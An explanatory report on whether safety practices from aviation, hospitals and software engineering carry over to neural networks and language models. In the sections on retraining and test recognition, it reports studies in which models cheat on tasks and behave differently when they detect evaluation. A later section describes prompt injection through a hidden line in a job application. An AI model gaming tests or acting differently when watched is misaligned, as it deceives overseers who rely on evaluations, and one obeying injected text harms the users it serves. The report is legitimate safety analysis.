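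Macrae sets out the differences in a table, and these are the main ones:

| Principle in aviation and similar industries | Common practice in hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ask for reports of serious, specific or surprising events | Ask for reports of anything related to safety |
| Keep the volume low enough to review every report properly | Celebrate high numbers and try to raise them |
| Use reports to spot new or growing risks | Count and chart reports to track performance |
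| Expect reports to be incomplete, and investigate to get the full picture | Collect more data to make the reports themselves accurate |
| Have a group independent of daily operations run the system | Have staff report to their own managers |
| Make people answer to one another for improvements | Treat the number of incidents as a measure of safety |

Counting reports is a particularly bad way to measure safety. If reports of an error fall by half, the error may have become rarer, or staff may have got used to it and stopped reporting it. Reports can also rise after an airline warns its staff about a problem, because they look harder for it. The airline may welcome the rise, since it uses the reports to understand the problem rather than to estimate how common it is.

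England's reporting system has been very successful by number of reports. Sujan (2018), in *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, counted more than 4 million reports to the English system since 2003, or about 270,000 a year, against roughly 1.25 million to the US aviation system since 1976, or about 30,000 a year. The English figure may be much too low, since Macrae and Stewart put it at over two million a year. About a fifth of the 1.7 million reports that Macrae discusses were of patients falling, which hospitals could probably count better another way.

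Hospital staff told Sujan that their incident reports "disappeared into a black hole". They mostly did not know who read the reports or whether anything would change. Sujan also cites long-term studies that found little evidence of care becoming safer, though these studies can't show how far incident reporting was responsible.

Macrae's diagnosis is persuasive, but it is an expert's argument, not a controlled comparison. He does not measure how many accidents aviation's reports have prevented, or whether hospitals that follow aviation's principles harm fewer patients. He also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent investigator for English healthcare, the remedy his argument supports. Still, it is hard to dispute his basic point that a report can't prevent the next accident unless people investigate what happened and act on the findings, and this applies to reports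 about AI as well.

### Michigan's infection programme in England

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into one of a patient's large veins, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In Michigan, more than 100 intensive care units joined a programme called Keystone to prevent these infections, and their infection rates fell sharply. People often credited a checklist of five practices: cleaning hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, choosing a safer vein, and removing the line when the patient no longer needs it.

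Hospitals had known about these practices for years without following them consistently, so the checklist was probably only part of the explanation. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes how each unit formed a team with a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. The teams had coaching, regular conference calls and statewide meetings twice a year. Researchers who later tried to explain the programme's success thought the units had come to see infections as a problem they could solve and did not want to fall behind their peers. They developed this theory after the programme had succeeded, so its success doesn't test the theory.

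The effect was probably real. The original evaluation had no control group, but later studies provided stronger evidence. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others nearby, which found that deaths in hospital had fallen, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme also cut infections faster than the general trend.

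England tried to reproduce it between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan, which more than 200 intensive care units joined. By the end, adult units reported 1.48 infections per 1,000 days that patients had a central line, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in adult units. The programme would have looked like a great success in a simple before-and-after study.

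But English units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units, and also among patients who caught them outside intensive care, where the programme wasn't trying to change anything. Most of the improvement might therefore have happened anyway. Some waiting units may have picked up the programme's ideas early, which would hide part of its effect, but that less easily explains the fall outside intensive care.

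Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units and interviewed 98 of their staff. Seventeen of the units were in the Matching Michigan programme. Of these, one transformed its practices, five stepped up work they were already doing, and eleven changed little. One reason was that the programme's central practices weren't new. The Department of Health had been promoting similar ones since 2007, often in ways staff found harsh. Many staff saw the programme as another order from above, and some suspected the government would use their infection figures to shame them.

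The English programme also left out much of what had accompanied the checklist in Michigan. English units attended two training events but did not meet again, and few people joined the online sessions. Michigan's organisers had asked infection-control staff from outside each intensive care unit to report its infections, whereas English units could choose how to collect the data. That makes the English figures harder to trust, because a unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections.

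English patients did get fewer infections, and earlier campaigns may already have supplied much of what the programme was meant to provide, so it would be unfair to call this cargo-cult adoption. A practice can fail to add anything because the new field lacks the conditions it needs, or because the field already gets most of the benefit from something else. No one could have told from the infection rate alone which had happened, or even that there was something to explain.

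### Adapting a practice without losing it

People who study these programmes usually recommend adapting a practice to local conditions, but that advice is of little use without knowing which parts make the practice effective. Michigan's teams could change the format of their tools and the order they introduced them in, but all had to introduce the same measures. England kept the clinical content nearly the same but changed the meetings, the leadership and the way units counted infections, and these may have mattered more than the content. Rewriting the checklist doesn't seem to be enough either. A few Ontario hospitals wrote their own, and the researchers found no substantial difference in results between versions.

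Macrae and Stewart think hospitals should keep learning from other industries, despite these disappointments. They advise comparing particular kinds of work, because healthcare and aviation are each too varied to compare as wholes. An anaesthetist monitoring a patient has something in common with an operator in a nuclear control room. A family doctor, who works mostly alone and has to diagnose complicated problems, may have more to learn from aircraft maintenance engineers than from pilots. Borrowers then need to find out what supports the practice in its original setting and redesign it for the new one.

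Their best example is the independent investigator that England set up for healthcare in 2017, the first of its kind in the world. It follows the principles of accident investigation in aviation, shipping and railways by staying independent of the rest of the health system and looking for causes without assigning blame. But hospitals have no flight recorders, and patients' families are often the only people who saw everything that happened, so its investigators have to work differently. The new body provides much of what Macrae found missing from incident reporting. The example doesn't yet show that patients are safer, and Macrae worked on the research behind it.

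They are more cautious about another aviation practice, the minimum equipment list. Most aircraft have something broken at any time, and this document, which can run to more than 400 pages, lists for crews and engineers which faults are safe to fly with and under what conditions. Operating theatres could use something similar, but about a fifth of operations begin with equipment missing. A hospital that enforced such a list strictly might have to delay many of them, and one that didn't would teach its staff to ignore the list. Hospitals would probably do better to fix their equipment supply first.

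## What is different about learned systems?

Hospitals struggled with aviation's practices mostly because of how people worked. AI companies can fail in the same way, but even a conscientious company would also struggle because many of these practices depend on facts about aircraft that are not true of neural networks.

Those practices have an excellent record. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone who took a commercial jet every day at 2022 accident rates would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The report examines what happens to this kind of engineering when cars, medical robots and power grids contain learned components. It does not focus on chatbots, and it covers developments only through the end of 2024. But most of the problems it identifies come from learning from data, so frontier models have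 them too.

### Eight steps for building a critical system

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in eight simplified steps how engineers build a system such as an autopilot. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they call themselves outsiders to AI.

| Step | For an autopilot | Which AI systems make it hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Weather, aerodynamics, pilots, sensors and how they fail | General-purpose models |
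| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the aircraft's altitude within a set range | General-purpose models |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The aircraft pitches down without a command | General-purpose models |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | General-purpose models |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Show that they deal with every hazard, including new ones that the safeguards create | General-purpose models |
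| 6. Specify how the system works | The design of the control software | All learned systems |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Review and test the software against the specification | All learned systems |
| 8. Make the overall safety case | Argue that the other steps justify letting the aircraft fly | Any system with a gap in an earlier step |

Car engineers building a camera that finds pedestrians for automatic brakes, for example, can get through the first five steps because they know about roads, speeds and what happens when brakes fail. They have trouble at the sixth, because nobody wrote down how the camera's neural network would tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. That makes the seventh hard too, because verification relies largely on understanding how the system works in every circumstance.

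Even the first step is difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to plan holidays or to help run a chemical plant, and the hazards of those uses are completely different. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications have to do the first five steps themselves. They suggest that model developers work out which general claims about a model would be most useful to those companies.

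The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft. Amodei proposes regulating frontier models the way the agency regulates aircraft, but a frontier model is more like the software. A faithful copy of aviation's system would therefore certify each product that uses the model. Testing the model itself still makes sense for the dangers Amodei lists, since a model that can help build biological weapons is dangerous in many products.

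In aviation, too, some of these steps are much harder than others. Bloomfield and Rushby say no modern aircraft accident has come from a verification failure, even though engineers mostly use fairly elementary methods such as code review and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to the fifth step, sometimes because of mistakes in the first four. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the automatic system MCAS, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Verification, which aviation has mastered, is therefore difficult for learned systems. For general-purpose models, the steps where aviation engineers still make their worst mistakes are also difficult.

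Proposals for more rigorous AI engineering can miss this. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme aims to give AI systems a formal specification, a mathematical model of the world and a program that verifies one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer it to the company and government frameworks they had examined, but find only three of the eight steps in it. It does not explicitly address hazard analysis or validating the requirements, which they consider among the most failure-prone steps.

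### Training examples in place of a specification

An engineer can check an ordinary software component against a written description of what it should do. The National Academies committee says that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification. The examples are always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Writing a better description isn't easy either, because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels what it means for a picture to contain a car.

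Engineers have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between its training examples, so that an input partway between two examples gets a response partway between their answers. This assumption sometimes fails. Researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, classified it as an ostrich.

The training examples can also specify the wrong rule, as with the pneumonia network that associated disease with a metal token. Such a rule can fit the examples about as well as the one the designers wanted.

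Without a complete specification, engineers can't verify a network the way they verify an autopilot, so they have to estimate by testing how often it goes wrong. The National Academies committee compares an image classifier that labels 97% of pictures correctly with critical systems, which commonly have to meet an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts mistakes per picture, the second is often stated per hour of operation, and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. Still, the committee seems right to conclude that better learning alone won't close a gap of this size. It wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when the learned part is wrong.

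### An operating domain without clear edges

A self-driving car's operating domain might be limited to freeways in daylight and good weather. To stay within that domain, the car has to detect when it is leaving it. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but recognising fog may require a camera and another learned component. That component also makes mistakes, so the car will sometimes drive itself outside its domain.

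New things also appear inside the operating domain, such as a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when the engineers collected their data. A car can slow down and keep its distance if it detects that an object is unfamiliar. But training it to do that requires examples of unfamiliar objects, and engineers normally use such examples to train the car to recognize the objects, which makes them familiar. They can hold some back for a test, but the test is valid only if future unfamiliar objects resemble the ones held back. The National Academies committee points out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

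A surprise of this kind occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, apparently more than the company's remote operators could handle. Stopping may be sensible for one car that cannot resolve a situation, but it works much less well when many stop at once.

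A general-purpose language model hardly has an operating domain, because people can type anything into it. The developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but that doesn't stop unusual requests from reaching the model. A safety claim that applies only under stated conditions therefore covers a much smaller share of the situations a chatbot will face than of those an autopilot will face.

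### No way to calculate the whole from the parts

Byrnes's former colleagues could trust their solar instrument because they could calculate its behaviour from its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that engineers need validated models, which are simplified descriptions of how a system works that are accurate enough for the job.

Researchers are learning what some individual neurons in a large neural network do, but they can't yet combine those findings into a reliable prediction of how the whole network will behave. Carchidi cites three philosophers of science who say there is no established theory of how deep networks generalise from their training data to new cases.

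Suppose testers make a thousand attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model and all of them fail. The developer knows how the model responded to those attempts, but it wants to know how the model will respond to the millions of people who will use it next month. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers need theories to get "from something measured to something useful". Aircraft engineers have such theories for metal fatigue. Without such theories for AI models, Bloomfield and Rushby think, testing and red teaming give very low confidence in a model's safety, at least by the standards of critical systems.

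That judgement is fair for rare disasters but too harsh for ordinary faults. If a model gives bad medical advice on one test question in fifty, and the questions resemble those patients ask, that is enough to conclude that patients will get bad advice, even without a theory of neural networks.

### Retraining weakens the record

An aircraft type earns trust over years in service, but its record counts only if people know that the aircraft flying today is the same, in the ways that matter, as the one that built the record. Bloomfield and Rushby's minimum requirements for trusting any system include that its developers know exactly which version they have and which version each piece of evidence is about.

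The National Academies committee says that when a learned system encounters new vehicles or new diseases, people need to continually collect examples of them and retrain the system. This retraining keeps the system safe, but it also makes its earlier safety record less relevant. In conventional software, engineers can often see which parts an update affects and test those thoroughly. Retraining can adjust weights throughout the network, so engineers can't easily tell which behaviours have stayed the same.

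A finding about one version of a model can go out of date with the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on two successive versions of Anthropic's model Fable. Both were given a task that they could complete by cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the figure fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that anyone who found that telling Fable 5.1 about a test made little difference would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

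### Systems that recognise a test

A bridge carries a test load the same way it carries traffic. All load testing depends on this, though engineers rarely need to state it. Language models, however, may not behave the same way in tests as they do in use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the activity inside six models as they read either real conversations or questions from standard tests. They built a simple measure of whether that activity looked more like a test or real use. Given one example of each, the measure ranked the test question as more test-like more than 70% of the time for every model, when taken at the best place in the network. Real conversations and test questions also differ in style and subject, which weakens this as evidence that the models represent being tested. The models showed signs of recognising a test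 in at most about 6% of their answers, and those answers didn't match the internal measure well. Reading what a model writes is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test.

Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which strengthening or weakening the internal signal of this recognition changed how safely models behaved, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that suppressing the signal in one of its models sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave when given a staged opportunity. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that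 models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions pushed its performance in opposite directions. The models that most often misidentified the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

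We therefore can't assume that models always behave better when tested. But a bias of unknown direction is harder to correct for. An engineer can adjust for a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, but not for one that might be wrong by any amount in either direction. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

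### Instructions and data in the same stream

Computer security also has a practice that depends on how a system is built. Many websites store information in databases that they control with a language called SQL. In an *SQL injection* attack, someone types part of a database command into a box meant for something else, such as a name. A badly written website pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs it.

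Developers have an excellent fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of break-ins and better defaults.

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to score a job application in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. This is *prompt injection*, and it resembles SQL injection, which web developers prevent with parameterised queries. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. Parameterised queries work by enforcing a difference in how a database engine processes commands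 and data. A language model has no such built-in separation to enforce, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the application as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

Developers can label the untrusted text, or train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder but not to rule them out, and warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He is especially wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A company would clearly be engaging in cargo-cult adoption if it installed such a filter and declared the problem solved, as it could after fixing an SQL vulnerability.

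The practices that he thinks do carry over work outside the model. One is to give a model that is reading a stranger's email no more power than the stranger has. If the model can't send money or delete files, a hidden instruction to do so has no effect. This works the same way as in ordinary security and doesn't depend on how the model handles text. He suggests that if the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

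### Achiam, Byrnes and Leveson

Joshua Achiam thought that AI safety researchers were wrong to reject other fields' practices. In posts from 2021 and 2022, which Byrnes quotes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he called this one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. He wanted them to "sit down and actually write a damn specification", which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

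AI companies have since written much of this. One commenter on Byrnes's essay says much of the safety work on products like ChatGPT consists of writing a huge specification of how the model should respond in various situations, such as when someone asks for medical advice or a biological weapon. Another thinks today's models are fairly easy to align this way. These are impressions from a comment thread, but they suggest Achiam's advice was more practical than his critics expected.

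However, these documents specify what the model should do, which belongs to the second and fourth of Bloomfield and Rushby's steps. They don't describe how the finished network works, as the sixth step requires, so a developer can train a model on an excellent document and still have no way to verify that the model will follow it.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could even write the document for the kind of AI he worries about. He imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have given Bezos instructions for running a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its owners couldn't have specified.

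A natural objection is that people only need to specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list could just say "Don't do bad things", and it would be no easier to guarantee that the AI follows a 300-page version. The point about loopholes is convincing, but the claim that a longer list adds nothing goes too far. A long list can settle cases where well-meaning people disagree about what is bad, which is one reason countries have long legal codes.

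Byrnes calls aviation-style engineering practices the bare minimum for making such an AI safe, though he thinks nobody can currently apply them to it. Developers can test an AI in a closed setting, but they won't get a second attempt once AIs have a real opportunity to take power permanently. Gradual progress doesn't reassure him. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it wouldn't help to test one a tenth of the size and then keep doubling it. He guesses that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives more than its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

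The commenter who gave the example of a device that lightning must never strike draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The commenter suggests that engineers can avoid the problem by starting from the outcomes they can't accept, as in hazard analysis, instead of specifying everything a system does. This resembles the objection about the law, except that the AI doesn't have to interpret and obey the rule, because engineers can build a separate safeguard to keep the system out of dangerous states.

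Nuclear power shows how well this can work. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a protection system can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, and only needs to keep those within safe limits, without tracking the details inside. Another of Byrnes's commenters proposes something similar for AI, including limits on electricity and computing power and a switch to cut the data centre's power, which engineers can understand thoroughly even if they don't understand the AI.

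Leveson's approach therefore probably works for AI where the harm, or the lead-up to it, produces a simple sign that people can measure from outside the system. An agent's attempt to move money is easy to detect and block, but engineers need some understanding of the model to catch a subtle flaw in the code it writes or a slightly misleading answer to a patient. Developers have begun to apply this kind of hazard analysis to real AI systems, with some success.

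Achiam and Byrnes disagree mostly about what AI will be doing, and less about engineering. If people use a model for tasks like those in its tests, and can recover from its mistakes, detailed documents and repeated testing may be enough. Byrnes's argument gets stronger as the model's work moves further from what developers can try out in advance.

### How unusual are these problems?

Other fields share some of these difficulties, and society can still regulate some things it doesn't fully understand. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and chemists can't calculate a new drug's effects on patients from its structure. Regulators still approve drugs for stated uses after trials on large numbers of people, then watch for side effects too rare to show up in the trials.

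Drug trials work partly because the pill on sale contains the same compound as the pill in the trial, so a good trial can remain useful for decades. The drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but patients know they are, so researchers often conceal who is receiving the real drug. AI developers could take a similar precaution by making tests indistinguishable from real use, but they would have to keep improving the tests as models got better at detecting them.

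Conventional software has a lot in common with learned systems. Large programs often have incomplete specifications, and companies update them constantly. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Test recognition also predates AI, since Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. But people had written that software deliberately, and engineers could find and replace the code responsible. Nobody can yet do that reliably with an unwanted behaviour in a neural network.

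Human organisations may be the closest comparison to learned systems. A bank can't specify everything an employee will do or see what the employee is thinking, and staff behave better when an inspector is visiting. So banks limit what each person can do alone and have people check one another. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests approaching AI systems the same way, as a problem of building reliable institutions from unreliable people. That approach depends on the checkers not sharing the faults of those they check, but copies of one model share all their training, and even separately trained models can fail on the same inputs.

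Other fields have faced each of these difficulties, but they usually manage one by relying on something AI lacks. Drug regulators can do without a theory of how a drug works because the drug stays the same, and software engineers can change a program often because they can read it. A frontier model is hard to understand and also changes often. Drug regulation is probably a better guide than aircraft certification for a model with a fixed version and one narrow job, such as reading X-rays, but it is a much worse guide for a general-purpose model that the developer replaces every few months.

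## Do test coverage and redundancy work with neural networks?

Researchers have tested two software engineering techniques, test coverage and redundancy, on neural networks or on code written by AI models. Test coverage measures how much of a system its tests have exercised. Redundancy means having several versions of a system do the same job, so that the others can outvote one that goes wrong. The reason coverage works in ordinary software does not carry over to neural networks. Redundancy still helps, at least for programs written by AI, but much less than theory predicts.

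### From lines of code to neurons

If a program has a thousand lines and its tests run eight hundred of them, its *code coverage*, counted by lines, is 80%. The other two hundred lines could contain bugs that these tests can't reveal, because a bug in a line does nothing until the line runs. A programmer who sees the gap can write tests that run those lines, then fix any bugs the new tests reveal.

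*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes increasingly strict ways to measure coverage. Statement coverage, as in the example, is the easiest to achieve and the weakest at finding bugs. Edge coverage counts the jumps between parts of a program, such as both outcomes of an "if". Path coverage counts whole routes through the program, which takes far more effort and finds more bugs.

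A neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. In many networks a negative total becomes zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to later layers, which looks rather like a line of code that didn't run. The developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold *t*:

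neuron coverage = (neurons that some test input activates above *t*) / (all neurons)

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons, five in a middle layer and one output neuron. They rescale each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0, the test activates four of the six neurons, which is 67% coverage. When the threshold is 0.75, the same test on the same network activates only one, which is 17% coverage.

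A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron counts as covered only if its activation exceeds a threshold that the tester has to choose. That choice greatly affects the measured coverage. In the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, ordinary sets of test images covered 86% of the neurons on average at a threshold of 0, and 1.2% at 0.75.

Yan and colleagues point out a deeper difference between ordinary programs and neural networks. Running a new statement in a program usually tests a new part of the program's behaviour. A network's behaviour changes continuously, and it may depend more on the pattern of activation across all the neurons than on which of them are active. Two pictures could activate exactly the same neurons at different strengths and get different labels, so a set of tests could activate every neuron and still miss the combination that causes a mistake.

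Developers also respond differently when a neural network fails a test. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that programmers improve a program by fixing the bugs that tests reveal, whereas developers usually improve a network by retraining it with the test examples. Retraining can also change behaviour the tests never examined.

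### More coverage without more defects

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage helps testers find defects. They altered sets of 100 images, spread evenly over the possible answers, using two standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes that make a network err. They counted each successful attack as a defect. To raise coverage, they added a term to the attacks that rewarded spreading activity over more neurons, and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images, for networks that read handwritten digits, labelled small photographs or steered a car.

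Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with defects in only two results, both from one digit-reading network under one attack. The correlation was negative in 33, though mostly weak. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to push the networks towards particular answers.

The negative results may partly reflect how the researchers raised coverage. An attack that also has to raise coverage will probably do worse at its first goal, and the average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for coverage to 35% with the largest reward. So the experiment is better evidence that raising coverage doesn't help than that coverage itself does harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn against making coverage the target of testing, but they don't call coverage useless.

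Yan and colleagues tested whether covering more neurons produces a better network. In each of ten rounds, they added the 250 attack images that raised coverage most to the training data and retrained the networks. Coverage rose, but resistance to attack did not rise steadily with it. Across a dozen versions of the coverage measure and eleven measures of quality, no correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.4. Dong and colleagues had already found limited correlation in a study of 100 networks.

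Yan and colleagues also found that images could fool a network without raising its coverage. This seems to me the most damaging result for borrowing test coverage, because the failures testers want to find may lie outside the parts that coverage marks as untested. In ordinary software, covered lines can contain bugs too, but a programmer at least knows that an uncovered line is worth checking.

Other researchers had tried to improve on the original measure. DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, divides each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. It also counts activations outside that range and records which neurons are most active in each layer, a rough equivalent of a path through a program. Another measure, *surprise adequacy*, measures how far the network's response to an input is from its responses to the training data, instead of how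 much of the network the tests cover. That suits a learned system better, and its developers reported large gains from retraining on surprising inputs. But in Yan and colleagues' comparison, none of these measures had a strong link to robustness. Most of them also rose and fell together, which helps explain why changing the formula made so little difference.

Researchers disagree about whether code coverage is linked to software quality. Yan and colleagues say many studies have established the link. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva and others that found no such correlation, and suggest that code coverage may not mean much on its own. If they are right, developers of neural networks borrowed a practice with a weaker record than its popularity suggested.

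Even so, code coverage has a modest use whether or not the percentage predicts anything, because it shows programmers which lines no test has run. They can read one of those lines, work out what it should do, and write a test that runs it. For most of the history of neural networks, hardly anyone could do the same for a neuron that no test had activated.

### Neurons that people can read

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks long believed that neurons often mix unrelated things. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In one open language model, about 90% of poles seemed to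 have one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Many of the apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, describes the audits behind the 90% as preliminary, and says the figure depends on what counts as a single thing.

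An Anthropic study that followed in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports a narrower claim. It found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron can still add different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in the study adds "John" both when the model is naming the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A test about the Bible would cover that neuron but show nothing about how the model handles questions on hacking.

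These findings do suggest a better way to measure neuron coverage. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd percentile of their own usual values. A low threshold therefore mostly counts activity that has little effect. A better measure would count a neuron as covered only when a test pushes its activation to one of these extremes, and would track the high and low extremes separately.

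Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A tester with such descriptions might notice that no test had strongly activated the neurons for drug doses, and write some questions about them. Testers would then have a readable list of gaps, which is the modest benefit that code coverage provides in ordinary software.

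Even if somebody could explain every neuron a model needs, a test that activated each of them at some point would cover very few of their combinations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token, a word or piece of a word, for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so activating one neuron in a test does not amount to testing a fact.

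Researchers might do better by counting circuits, which are groups of neurons that work together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) presents a method for tracing which neurons cause a particular output. A measure based on these circuits would resemble path coverage. It would probably have the same problem, since the number of paths grows much faster than the number of tests anyone can run.

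The 2026 findings weaken one objection to neuron coverage, that individual neurons mean nothing on their own. They don't show that tests which activate more neurons find more failures, and the older experiments that looked for this link used image and driving networks far smaller than today's language models. Someone could repeat Harel-Canada's experiment on a language model, counting only strong activations. Unless an experiment like this finds a link, a developer's report of high neuron coverage is not good evidence of thorough testing.

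Readable neurons may be more useful for other safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

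### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long used redundancy in hardware. If one of three identical sensors wears out, the other two can outvote it, because parts usually wear out at different times. But three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so they fail on the same input. *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, is meant to avoid this problem. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system takes the majority answer.

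Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two versions fail, which happens with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among them should fail on about three in a million. Adding two programs would therefore reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 300, but only if the versions fail independently.

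In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 students at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a small number of mistakes, mostly in geometry, explained most of the shared failures.

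Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers never copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that every version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version ever fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They will instead fail together on one in ten thousand, because both fail only on the same hard 1%.

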